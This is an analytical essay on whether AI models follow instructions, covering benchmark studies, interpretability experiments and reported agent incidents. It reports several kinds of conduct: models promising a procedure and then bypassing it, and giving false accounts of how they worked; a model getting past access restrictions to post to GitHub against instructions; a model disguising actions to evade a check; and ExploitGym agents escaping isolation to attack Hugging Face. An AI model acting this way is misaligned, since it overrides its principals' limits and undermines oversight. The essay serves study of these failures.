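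Training carried over to new constraints to some extent. After one model was trained on constraints that don't appear in IFBench, its score on the benchmark's constraints about words rose from 7 to 48 per cent, and its score on those about sentences rose from 13 to 37 per cent. Memorised responses could not produce gains this large, but the scores are still much lower than one would expect of someone who understood that constraints are meant to be followed.

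The training also lowered the same model's score on AlpacaEval, in which another model judges the general quality of answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. Like the tiramisu recipe that was worse for repeating no word, this drop suggests that a model can get better at following instructions literally while getting worse at serving their purpose. A person asked for such a recipe might check whether the user really meant it. But nobody in these experiments gave people the same prompts, so we don't know how often they would follow the instruction literally, follow its purpose, or ask.

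### The same request in other words

Someone who can follow an instruction should be able to follow it when it is reworded. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write nine variants of each of the 541 prompts in IFEval. Three reworded the prompt, three added a compatible requirement, and three changed a detail such as the required word count. A model passed a case only if it satisfied the original and all nine variants.

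Of the 46 models tested, GPT-5 had the smallest drop. It satisfied 95.9 per cent of the original prompts but passed only 78.4 per cent of the cases. GPT-3.5, a much older model, fell from 61.6 to 27.9 per cent.

The drops are large, but most of each one comes from requiring ten successes in a row. If GPT-5 had failed 4.1 per cent of prompts at random, it would have passed 0.959¹⁰ of the cases, or about 66 per cent. It did better because its failures were concentrated in certain cases, as they would be if some requirements were hard for it in any wording. The cases made up of an original prompt and its three rewordings isolate the effect of wording. GPT-5 satisfied all four prompts in 90.4 per cent of these cases, so in about one case in eighteen it satisfied the original but failed at least one rewording.

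In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter model for texts with word limits from 50 to 800, in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many successes into failures, even though the texts that met the first limit would also have met the second.

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 short factual requests, each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and expressed each target in several ways without changing the requirement. They tested thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are much more recent than most of those in other studies. The main results exclude two Gemini models that hardly ever complied under any wording.

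| Wording, where N is the target | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

In a further round, the wording "Use no word count except N" reduced compliance to 18.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain wording but fifth with this one, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first.

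Negative words alone do not seem to explain why some wordings lower compliance. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" has two negatives and did not lower compliance. Zhan and colleagues also tested nine models on a sentence with no negatives, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", and compliance fell from 54.9 to 36.7 per cent. They conclude that several features matter together, including the length of the sentence and how late the number comes.

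A simpler pattern also fits their results. The three wordings at the top of the table contain the phrase "exactly N words". The three at the bottom don't, and neither does the sentence that ends "should be exactly N". A longer positive sentence that keeps the phrase lowered the score by only 6.7 points. The models may therefore have been responding partly to a familiar phrase, which must have appeared very often in their training data, and less to what the whole sentence required. This pattern was noticed after the fact in a handful of sentences and would need to be tested on new ones. If it held up, it would be evidence against the idea that a single internal structure handles the requirement however the user words it.

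When the researchers asked six models to use a keyword exactly once, an "avoid" wording cut compliance from 77.4 to 44.3 per cent. The models mostly left the keyword out, as if told to avoid it. But when the answer had to be in JSON, a strict data format, the "avoid" wording did best, with 20.6 per cent compliance against 13.1.

Five people judged what the counting instructions meant. All of them took "Your answer should have no length other than N words" to require exactly N words, though this wording lowered the models' compliance by 12 points. Ambiguity therefore probably doesn't explain the drop. But the study didn't ask these people to write answers, so it compares how people understand an instruction with how models carry it out. People might miscount more often too when an instruction is worded awkwardly.

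A strict count also doesn't measure how far off each answer was. With the plain wording, answers were off by 0.71 words on average, including the half that were exactly right, so a typical miss was one or two words. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", the average miss was about four words. If the target is meant to make a caption fit a box, nine words instead of eight will often fit, but twelve may not. So the awkward wording also made the answers less likely to serve the limit's likely purpose.

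Writing exactly eight words without a draft is not easy. The models had little room to count, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off, so their absolute scores are weak evidence of what they could do with time to check. The differences between wordings are more informative, because the counting was equally hard for all of them.

### Doing the job the instructed way

All these experiments used instructions about the finished text, but instructions can also cover how to do the work. An auditor may want an assistant to open fifty files one at a time, because a quick summary of the batch could miss what he is looking for. The final report might look the same whether or not the assistant opened the files that way.

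In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested instructions of this kind on six models with access to tools, including one for reading a single file and one for checking a whole batch. The software logged every tool a model used, so Shin could compare what the model said it would do with what it did. In the first experiment, the six models took the shortcut in all sixty sessions under the default prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then bypassed it ten times out of ten.

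If we take the model's agreement at face value, this is uptake without compliance. The striking crane driver is different because he says openly that he won't lift the girder. But a reply like "Yes, I will read each file individually" is what usually follows such a request in text, so it is weak evidence that the model registered the instruction and then set it aside.

The 0 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the default prompt, which Shin gives as "check these files", doesn't mention a method. If the models had no other instruction about how to read the files, the result shows only that they take shortcuts they haven't been told to avoid. The models' promises suggest that they did have such an instruction, but the paper's description isn't clear enough to be sure. When the prompt added "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied in at least 90 per cent of sessions, while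 Llama 3.3 complied in 10 per cent and GPT-4o in none.

Another variation mentioned a deadline the next day. That would normally be a reason to hurry, yet Claude Sonnet 4's compliance with the slow method rose from 0 to 100 per cent. Either the model responds to deadlines in an unexpected way or the prompts differed in more than the words Shin quotes. A prompt in the voice of a senior auditor also raised compliance in every model. Respect for authority is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the deadline often raised compliance as much or more.

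Compliance also depended heavily on the task:

| Instruction | Average compliance of six models |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, compare them, then decide | 20% |
| Read a file and report on it before going on to the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

Shin attributes the pattern to training. People who compare two answers see the text but not the tool log, so they reward a well-explained answer and can't reward a carefully followed procedure. This is plausible, and it would explain why the models skipped masking even though that task offered no batch tool. But Shin didn't train models with different rewards to test it. The 97 per cent may also have little to do with the instruction. Chatbots tend to give reasons, and a model that gives them whatever it is told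 would score well here. To check this, Shin would need to tell the models not to record reasons and see whether they stop, as Farajidizaji and Raina did with answers.

The paper gives three figures for compliance after Shin took the batch tool away: 75 per cent, 74.7 per cent and 100 per cent. Compliance rose from 0 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, but only to 24 per cent for Llama 3.3. The average for the three models tested is 74.7 per cent, which rounds to 75, and the 100 per cent figure excludes Llama.

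What the experiment shows about following instructions is less clear. Without the batch tool, the natural way to check files is to open them one by one, so the models may have done this because the alternative was gone, not because they had become more obedient. The result does show that two of the models could carry out the procedure, so inability doesn't explain why they hadn't done so before.

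In all thirty sessions, a single prompt pointing out the failure was also enough to get the model to follow the procedure. This doesn't show whether models treat departures from an instruction as errors, because they didn't find the error themselves. Shin also didn't try complaining to a model that had followed the procedure correctly, which would have shown whether it was checking its work or just giving in to the complaint.

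#### Whether the text could reveal it

Shin also offers two theorems, one of which is meant to prove that the gap between promise and action is inevitable when training rewards only the text. Shin correctly observes that, because the reward doesn't depend on actions, some of the models that would earn the highest possible reward serve users better than others. But it doesn't follow that training will produce one of the worse ones. A reward that is the same for two procedures doesn't favour either. Shin would need a further assumption, such as that shortcuts take fewer steps, to conclude that training leads to them. A developer could also score both the log and the text.

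According to the other theorem, nobody can detect the gap from the text alone. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing a message can't add information about its source. If two sessions end in the same text, no reader can tell from it which one followed the procedure. This is a good reason to keep logs, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of session always produce the same text. If a report mentions an odd phrase in the thirty-seventh file, that is some evidence that something read the file. Language models that judged sessions from the text alone were right 40 to 53 per cent of the time on average, with three answers to choose from, so the text did contain some information.

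Human judges did much worse, but their results don't support the theorem. Nine people without special expertise read the texts from a set of sessions, and a majority of them recognised none of the fifteen sessions in which the model had complied. Choosing at random among the three answers would get about five right, so the judges must have been biased towards a wrong answer, perhaps because they had become suspicious of every promise. A lack of information in the text wouldn't produce that bias.

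Shin ran the study alone, so an independent replication would help, particularly one that published the exact prompts with the results. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to today's agents, but the distinction between getting the result and following the method doesn't depend on those rates.

#### Instructions about the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can give instructions about that reasoning too. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and versions of Qwen3, followed instructions to reason in a particular language or format, or within a certain length. The best model complied in fewer than a quarter of its reasoning texts, and compliance fell as the problems got harder. Extra training on such instructions raised one model's compliance rate from 11 to 27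 per cent.

Here the method is text, so checking whether a model followed it does not require a tool log. The low scores fit Shin's explanation, since training commonly rewards the answer and does not constrain the reasoning. They also fit the more ordinary explanation that the models had rarely been given instructions of this kind.

Addition allows a stricter check on whether a model follows the method it was given, because each step has a definite result. In one experiment in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, the prompt spelt out a procedure for adding two numbers: add the last digits and the carry, write down a digit, remove the last digits and start again. The model had to write out the state of the calculation at each step, and then the sum. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 sums right, but all the intermediate steps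 were right in only 24 of those 90.

So in 66 cases the model reached the right sum without correctly carrying out the procedure it was given. Some of these may be harmless slips in the written steps, but the model probably often found the sum another way and produced the steps alongside it.

### Longer sums

The researchers also made the numbers longer without changing the procedure. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 per cent with five digits to 39 per cent with thirty-five, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82 per cent to zero.

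Even someone who understood addition perfectly would probably do worse on longer sums, because there are more places to slip. As a rough check, suppose a model has the same chance of getting each column right. A score of 90 per cent on five columns means about 98 per cent on each column, since 0.98⁵ is about 0.90. Thirty-five columns would then give a score of about 48 per cent. Qwen3-32B's 39 per cent is not far below that, and is roughly what a somewhat careless person might achieve. The same calculation gives about 25 per cent for Llama, which got none right, so something other than ordinary slips must have gone wrong.

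The contrast is sharper in models that the researchers trained to add. They trained each model on numbers up to a certain length and then tested it on slightly longer ones:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

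The models had learnt something that worked for numbers of the lengths they were trained on. Random errors can't explain why a model that is right 98.6 per cent of the time with numbers of up to thirty digits does so badly with thirty-two, since two more digits add only two more chances for an error.

Something other than the adding may have failed. In another version, the researchers gave the small Qwen model extra information about which column each digit belonged to, but none about carrying. It then got 73 per cent right with numbers one or two digits too long, and 34 per cent with those three or four digits too long, having got none right before. Part of its trouble was evidently keeping track of columns. A child who can add but can't line up long numbers has a similar problem, and we wouldn't say she meant something different by "plus". The researchers accept that their tests don't fully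 separate reading long numbers from adding them.

They say the quus problem predicts the collapse, but Kripke's sceptic doesn't predict that anyone will go wrong. He raises his doubt about a speaker who has answered every sum correctly and would go on doing so, and he would raise it about a model that never failed at any length. The collapse shows that the model starts getting sums wrong just beyond the lengths it was trained on, which is a more ordinary finding but matters more to someone who wants to use the model.

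#### From eggs to ceramic blanks

The same researchers think a better test would measure whether a model can form a general rule and apply it. They used 214 pairs of word problems with the same structure. In the first problem of one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the second, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model had to turn the first problem into a formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then use its own formula to solve the second.

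Qwen3-32B solved 91.6 per cent of the second problems directly, and Qwen3-8B solved 90.2 per cent. When they had to use their own formulas, the scores fell to 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. A benchmark that records only the answers would have given the models nearly equal scores and missed this difference.

The researchers then made the numbers larger and more awkward. Qwen3-32B had found the correct formula for 191 of the problems. It solved 181 of these with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the most difficult numbers. The researchers regard applying a formula to new values as a more direct test of rule-following than writing the formula down. That seems right in principle, but with very awkward numbers the test largely measures mental arithmetic, and a model may produce the correct formula and still miscalculate the answer.

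#### What the sceptic would accept

No finite test can answer Kripke's sceptic, since some bent rule will fit all the answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* objects that benchmarks only extend a finite record of use, but the same objection applies to the tests it proposes. In the test for abstraction, the model's formula is another set of signs, and the sceptic can ask what the model means by the minus sign in (a − b − c) × d, just as he asked the speaker with the marbles what he meant by "count". A test of whether the model can repeat a procedure can only cover finitely many repetitions.

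The researchers argue that ongoing correction holds a human speaker to a rule, while a model is tested only on a fixed list of questions and answers, with no correction afterwards. That is true of the test, but users and developers also correct chatbots outside tests.

Finite tests can rule out the bent rules that there is some reason to suspect, which matters more in practice than answering the sceptic. Kripke put the bend in quus at 57 because he was supposing that you had never added numbers that large, but nobody has a list of the sums a real person has done. Researchers who have trained a model themselves know exactly where its practice stopped. If the longest numbers in training had thirty digits, thirty-one is the place to look, and that is where Lucie-7B began to have trouble. If a model added correctly past that point and up to a thousand digits, the sceptic could move the bend further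 out, but nothing in the model's history would explain why it should be there.

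## Experiments on what happens inside a model when it is given an instruction

Counting how often a model's outputs match an instruction doesn't show how the instruction helped produce them. Researchers with access to a language model's network can record every number it computes while processing a prompt. They can also overwrite any of those numbers and let the computation continue, which nobody can do with a person following an order.

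### Reading the activity and changing it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of numbers long, which the next layer takes as input. These lists are the model's internal activity.

To make a probe, a researcher collects the lists of numbers that record a model's activity on many prompts and labels each list, for example "asks for three sentences" or "asks for four". She then fits a formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts one label if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. If the formula also predicts the labels for prompts she didn't use to fit it, the activity contains information about the label.

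The model may not use this information, even if a probe can detect it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it may be left over from earlier processing and ignored by later layers. The probe may also have detected something that only tends to accompany the label. In one experiment they describe, a model had learnt to misbehave when its prompt gave the year as 2024. Researchers built a detector from the difference in activity between the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", and it picked out the triggering prompts almost perfectly. But those prompts produced such distinctive activity that many unrelated detectors would have worked too, so the result doesn't show that the model recognised its behaviour as dangerous.

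To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activity. One way is to remove whatever the probe reads. If h is the list of numbers and w the list of the probe's weights, she replaces h with

h − (h·w / w·w) w.

If h were (3, 4) and the probe used only the first number, so that w was (1, 0), removing the probe's direction from h would leave (0, 4). A change in the model's behaviour after this removal suggests that the information mattered. If nothing changes, the model may have had another copy of the information elsewhere.

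A researcher can also copy activity from a run with one instruction into a run with another, which is called patching, or steer the model by adding a chosen list of numbers to its activity, multiplied by some strength. If the output changes as the instruction's content would suggest, the activity can control behaviour. But strong steering can disturb several things at once, or work by a route the model doesn't normally use. Patching in real activity is usually better evidence of what the model does without intervention.

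### An instruction without its words

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder et al., 2026) used patching to look for where a model stores an instruction. The experiments gave small OLMo-2 models pairs of tasks that differ only in the instruction. In one pair, the model receives an adjective such as "cold" and has to give either its comparative ("colder") or its antonym ("hot").

The researchers ran the model on the full prompt and recorded its activity at the instruction's last full stop, before the model reached the adjective. Then they ran it with a meaningless token in place of the instruction and replaced that token's activity with the recorded activity. The right answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next words. Since the instruction was missing from this run, the recorded activity must have carried some of its content.

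Patching two layers together often had the largest effect, which was greater than the sum of the effects of patching each alone. Testing the layers one at a time would therefore have underestimated how much the stored instruction mattered.

The researchers also collected 200 rewordings of each instruction, and a probe correctly identified a rewording's task over 98 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence that the model stores a requirement in the same way however the user words it, because the probe may rely on words that many of the rewordings share. Patching activity from one wording into a run with another would be a better test.

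The stored instruction seems to determine which parts of the network process the adjective. Different instructions activated much the same components in the early layers but different ones in later layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instructions act as "circuit selectors". They think that a model forms these summaries of instructions during pretraining, and that later training enables the summaries to select circuits. The tasks were very simple, and this evidence is weaker than the patching result because the researchers traced the strongest paths through the network without altering anything.

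### When the operator and the user disagree

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied instructions that a model can't follow together. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as beginning an answer with "Hello" or with "Greetings". They put one constraint in the system message, where an operator's instructions usually go, and the other in the user's message. They also tested each pair with the positions swapped, and checked the answers with programs.

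All eight models complied at least 94 per cent of the time when they received only one of the constraints. When the constraints conflicted, the models followed the system message between 10 and 96 per cent of the time.

To see whether the system message made a difference, the researchers also put both constraints into the user's message. Gemma-4-31B followed a constraint 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system message than when it came first in the user's message, while Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often when it was in the system message. This is close to the experiment needed for the fifth test, in which the same instruction appears with and without a mark of authority. Gemma responds to the mark in the intended way, though it may do so mechanically, without recognizing the authority behind it.

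The researchers fitted a probe to activity inside Llama-3.1-8B, the model that followed the system message in only 10 per cent of conflicts. Using activity from just before the model began to answer, the probe predicted which message it would follow with 97 per cent accuracy. Predictions based only on which constraints were in conflict, which way round they were and how the messages were phrased would have been right 80 per cent of the time. The activity therefore carried information beyond these surface features.

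The probe predicts what Llama will do, but not whether it has understood the instruction it is about to disregard. A network that is about to write "Hello" must differ somewhere from one that is about to write "Greetings". The probe therefore doesn't show that Llama is like the assistant who understands the builder's call and goes on eating his lunch. Someone watching the assistant's feet might likewise predict that he won't fetch the slab, but wouldn't learn whether he heard the call.

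The steering experiment is more informative. The researchers fitted a separate probe to each of four conflicts, averaged the probes' weights, and added a multiple of this average to the model's activity at one layer. Excluding garbled answers, the model then followed the system message 53 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent.

The push was the same whichever constraint was in the system message. When the system message asked for "Hello", the model usually began with "Hello", and when it asked for "Greetings", the model usually began with "Greetings". Since the push didn't change, the choice of word must have come from the system message, which the model would normally have disregarded. The same was true of bulleted and numbered lists. In these cases the losing instruction was evidently still available inside the model, which is fairly good evidence of something like uptake without compliance.

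The evidence is weaker for the other two conflicts. Steering worked when the system message asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, but hardly ever the other way round, so it may just have favoured plain English. It also damaged some answers. One that should have been in the present tense began "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money", and the checking program counted it as a success. In another, the model began with "Hello", as the system message required, then said it couldn't engage in conversation.

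Steering with the probe that best separated the outcomes raised compliance to only about 16 per cent. Even a very accurate probe may therefore fail to identify what controls the behaviour.

Some models mentioned the conflict in their answers. Gemma-3-27B did so 34 per cent of the time, but it then followed each of the conflicting instructions about equally often. Its prompt format merges the system message into the user's, so it may have detected the conflict without having a good way to distinguish the system's instructions from the user's.

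### Robots that take the usual object

Some robots run on networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four such networks that had learnt to pick up a particular object in each scene. The researchers kept the scene the same but asked for another object that the robot could see and reach. In simulation, the networks still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, and for the requested one in at most 13 per cent. Two of them did much the same on real robots.

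This had not been apparent from success at the original tasks. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a similar network trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of familiar tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for one that received them.

The networks in Jiang and colleagues' study did respond to language, however. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a random sentence, success on one group of tasks fell from at least 97 per cent to 12 per cent or less. Probes could also recover the name of the requested object from the networks' activity, but this information rarely determined which object the robot took.

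Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, argue that the instruction does pull the robot towards the named object, but a stronger habit overrides it. They compared the network's activity for the same object in the same scene when the instruction named that object and when it named another. Since only the instruction had changed, it had to be the source of any difference. They then amplified this difference without retraining the network, and the robot's success rate on one set of picking tasks rose from 3.8 to 53.0 per cent. When they instead shifted the signal associated with the habitual object onto the named one, success rose to 50.8 per cent.

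This failure differs from that of the striking crane driver, who understands the order and refuses it. The robot is more like a man who has changed jobs and, out of habit, drives to his old office on Monday morning, even though he knew where he was supposed to go. But the man will swear and turn round when he sees the old car park. Unless the robot shows a similar reaction, it is hard to say whether it has made a slip or has merely been pushed by two forces, one stronger than the other.

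Other studies have found similar gaps in language models. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), six models represented what the sender of a message wanted, such as whether she was asking for feedback, more reliably than they acted on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that probes could recover facts about a task from an agent's activity even when its choices were poor. But changing the text of the agent's reasoning strongly affected what it preferred to do next.

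### Signs that a model is about to comply

In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) fitted a probe to a model's internal activity before it wrote its first word, to predict whether it would follow an instruction. The probe predicted compliance fairly well on new tasks, scoring between 0.74 and 0.88, where chance is 0.5. But it did little better than chance on kinds of instruction not used to fit it.

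The probe did not carry over between types of instruction, such as from word limits to required keywords, as it should have if the model had a general state of being about to comply. The direction it found seems to depend more on how the prompt was phrased. Steering along that direction raised compliance only a little. Dong and colleagues also tried to predict compliance from the end of the prompt. Their probe beat the other methods they tried, including one based on how familiar the prompt was to the model, but they call it "far from being a reliable predictor".

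*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity can be used to predict a range of behaviours, including failures to follow a format, before the model produces any output. The title claims more than this, since it is the researchers who make the prediction from that activity. To show that the model itself registers what is coming, they would have to find that it uses the signal, for instance to warn the user or try another approach.

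*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) found that the activity inside a model that predicts a future behaviour differs from the activity that reflects a behaviour already in the text. This is some evidence that the predictive signal isn't just an early copy of the behaviour.

Instructions can also ask for something that never appears in the output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which Claude models wrote a sentence while instructed to think about an unrelated subject, such as aquariums. Internal activity associated with the subject rose above its usual level. In most of the models, it also rose when they were told not to think about the subject. In Claude Opus 4.1, the activity faded by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the sentence, and no test of outputs could have detected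 this apparent compliance.

### Adding on a clock

Addition is the case closest to Kripke's quus, a function that gives the same answers as addition only when both numbers are below 57. Researchers can examine how a network that adds correctly produces its sums, and check whether anything changes at 57.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that a small network learns for addition on a clock, where the numbers start again after the last one. Suppose there are twelve numbers, as on an ordinary clock face. The network in effect places each number at an angle, with 30 degrees between neighbours. It adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b, and gives every possible answer c the score

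cos(30° × (a + b − c)).

For 9 + 5, the right answer on the clock is 2, which gets a score of 1. The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score about 0.87, so a small disturbance could make one of them score highest. The network avoids this by using several clocks that turn at different speeds. On a clock with 150 degrees between neighbours, the right answer still scores 1, but its neighbours score about −0.87. If the network adds the scores from both clocks, the right answer gets a total of 2, its neighbours get 0, and no wrong answer gets more than 1.

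Larger language models seem to do something related. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) finds that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a steady rise, and proposes that the models add by rotating it. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) finds that some components estimate the size of the answer while others determine properties such as whether it is odd or even.

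*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a less orderly process, a "bag of heuristics" in which individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as results within a certain range, and each makes some answers more likely. The model produces the right answer because enough of these neurons favor it. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a clock could look like a collection of separate patterns to someone examining one neuron at a time.

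Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, also combines different methods. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it adds 36 and 59. One route estimates the rough size of the total, while another finds the last digit using something like a lookup table, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they produce 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

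The model's account of its procedure is false as a report of what happened in the network, but it could still be a good justification. A bookkeeper who sees at a glance that the total is 95 may write out the carrying if a customer challenges her, and the customer would have no reason to complain. But the model's account is not evidence of which procedure it followed. The earlier experiment, in which models reached the right sum despite faulty written steps, also suggests this.

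### Looking for the bend

The clock is the best answer to someone who suspects that a network is quadding rather than adding. The same rotation handles every pair of numbers, so the network would need extra machinery to change its behaviour at 57. Researchers can look for that machinery. They can also alter the rotation, which should change the answers on both sides of 57 together. Budding would call this tacit knowledge of the rule, because a single structure produces the whole pattern of answers.

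A bag of heuristics is less reassuring. If different neurons handle different ranges of numbers, the network might have nothing suitable for a range nobody has tested, and its answers there could be as odd as Kripke's 5. Haiku is in between. Its table of last digits, similar to one schoolchildren memorise, applies to any pair of numbers, but its estimate of the total may work only for numbers of a familiar size.

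Researchers sometimes find cases where a network stops following the rule it seemed to have learned. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes an earlier one-layer network that adds five-digit numbers but fails on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carried 1 has to pass through several columns. Testing random sums might easily miss this failure, but understanding how the network carries shows which sums to test. The later network built for the paper added six-digit numbers without error, and the paper explains the method it used.

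Kripke's sceptical argument also applies to the one-layer network. Like Smith, who forgets to carry, we can describe it as adding badly or as computing some other function perfectly. The second description fits the mechanism better, because no part is broken and the failures come from the way the network works. A more detailed account of the wiring would make that description fit even better, but it would still not show that the network should have answered 100000.

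The clock is open to the same objection. The cosine formula applies to any whole numbers, but the network it describes is finite, works with rounded numbers and stops giving sensible answers at some point. The formula is like the drawing of a machine in §193, and the network is like the machine. We can use the mechanism to predict what a system will do, but the sceptic asked what it ought to do. Calling a wrong answer a breakdown assumes that the network was supposed to produce the sum, as with the calculator whose cog melted.

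I think the sceptic is right about this, but it matters less for instructions than for meaning. When a user types "Add 77778 and 22222", the request determines the right answer, which is 100000 however the network is built. Whether the request guided the network or the output merely happened to match it depends on causes, which researchers can investigate by intervening. The sceptic can still ask what makes it true that the user meant addition, but that question is about the user and would arise just as much if she had given the sum to a child.

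This reply leaves the user to decide what counts as correct, so it doesn't show that the network treats any answer as a mistake. An intervention might help to test that too. Suppose researchers altered the route in Haiku that works out last digits, pushing it towards 4 for the sum of 36 and 59. If the model wrote 94 and went on, its two routes would just be combining their effects. If it wrote 94 and then changed it to 95 without the user objecting, something in the network would be checking the answer against something other than the route that produced it. The sceptic could still ask whether it was checking for the sum or for the quum, but he could ask the same about a child who crosses out 94.

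## Observed disobedience by deployed AI agents

Most experiments on whether AI systems follow instructions end after a single answer. A deployed agent may run for days, use tools that affect other people, and receive instructions that people wrote only to get a job done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that were discovered only when staff began using a long-running model inside the company.

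Field reports lack experimental controls because usually nobody reruns the same agent without the instruction to see what it would have done. Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there have been. Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki forum, which OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). According to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches.

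METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, wants independent investigators to establish which models took part in an incident, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take months. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* notes that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. "Deployed" therefore has to include agents that a developer uses internally.

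### Slack or GitHub

OpenAI had its long-running model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions tell entrants to submit them to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its outside access, then posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

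The model disobeyed one instruction by following another. Under OpenAI's published ranking of instructions, the Slack instruction should have taken priority over text the model found while working, unless the staff had also told the model to follow the contest's rules.

OpenAI doesn't quote the model's reasoning, so the model may have lost track of the Slack instruction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. The hour of effort doesn't show that the model remembered the instruction, because a model that had forgotten it would also work hard to get past an obstacle.

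OpenAI writes that earlier models "were less persistent" and gave up on the GitHub submission when they couldn't find a way past the restrictions. This suggests that they had been trying to submit. If so, they followed the Slack instruction because the restrictions stopped them, and someone counting only public posts would have found no disobedience.

In another case, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When an automatic check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing and tried again. It said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get round the check. The model had evidently detected the check, but a check isn't an instruction, and since the model was open about getting round it, it may have assumed that nobody minded.

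### What the agents wrote before attacking Hugging Face

The fullest record comes from July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents break into test software. Each agent had instructions to use one specified flaw and a warning that it would fail if it used any other approach. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

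METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the program that would score them and hoped to learn about it from Hugging Face's systems.

The agents seem to have noticed and understood the limits of their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task, though it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. The agent that wrote "We should continue" recognised the limit and gave reasons for crossing it, so it both knowingly disregarded the instruction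 and treated it as outweighed.

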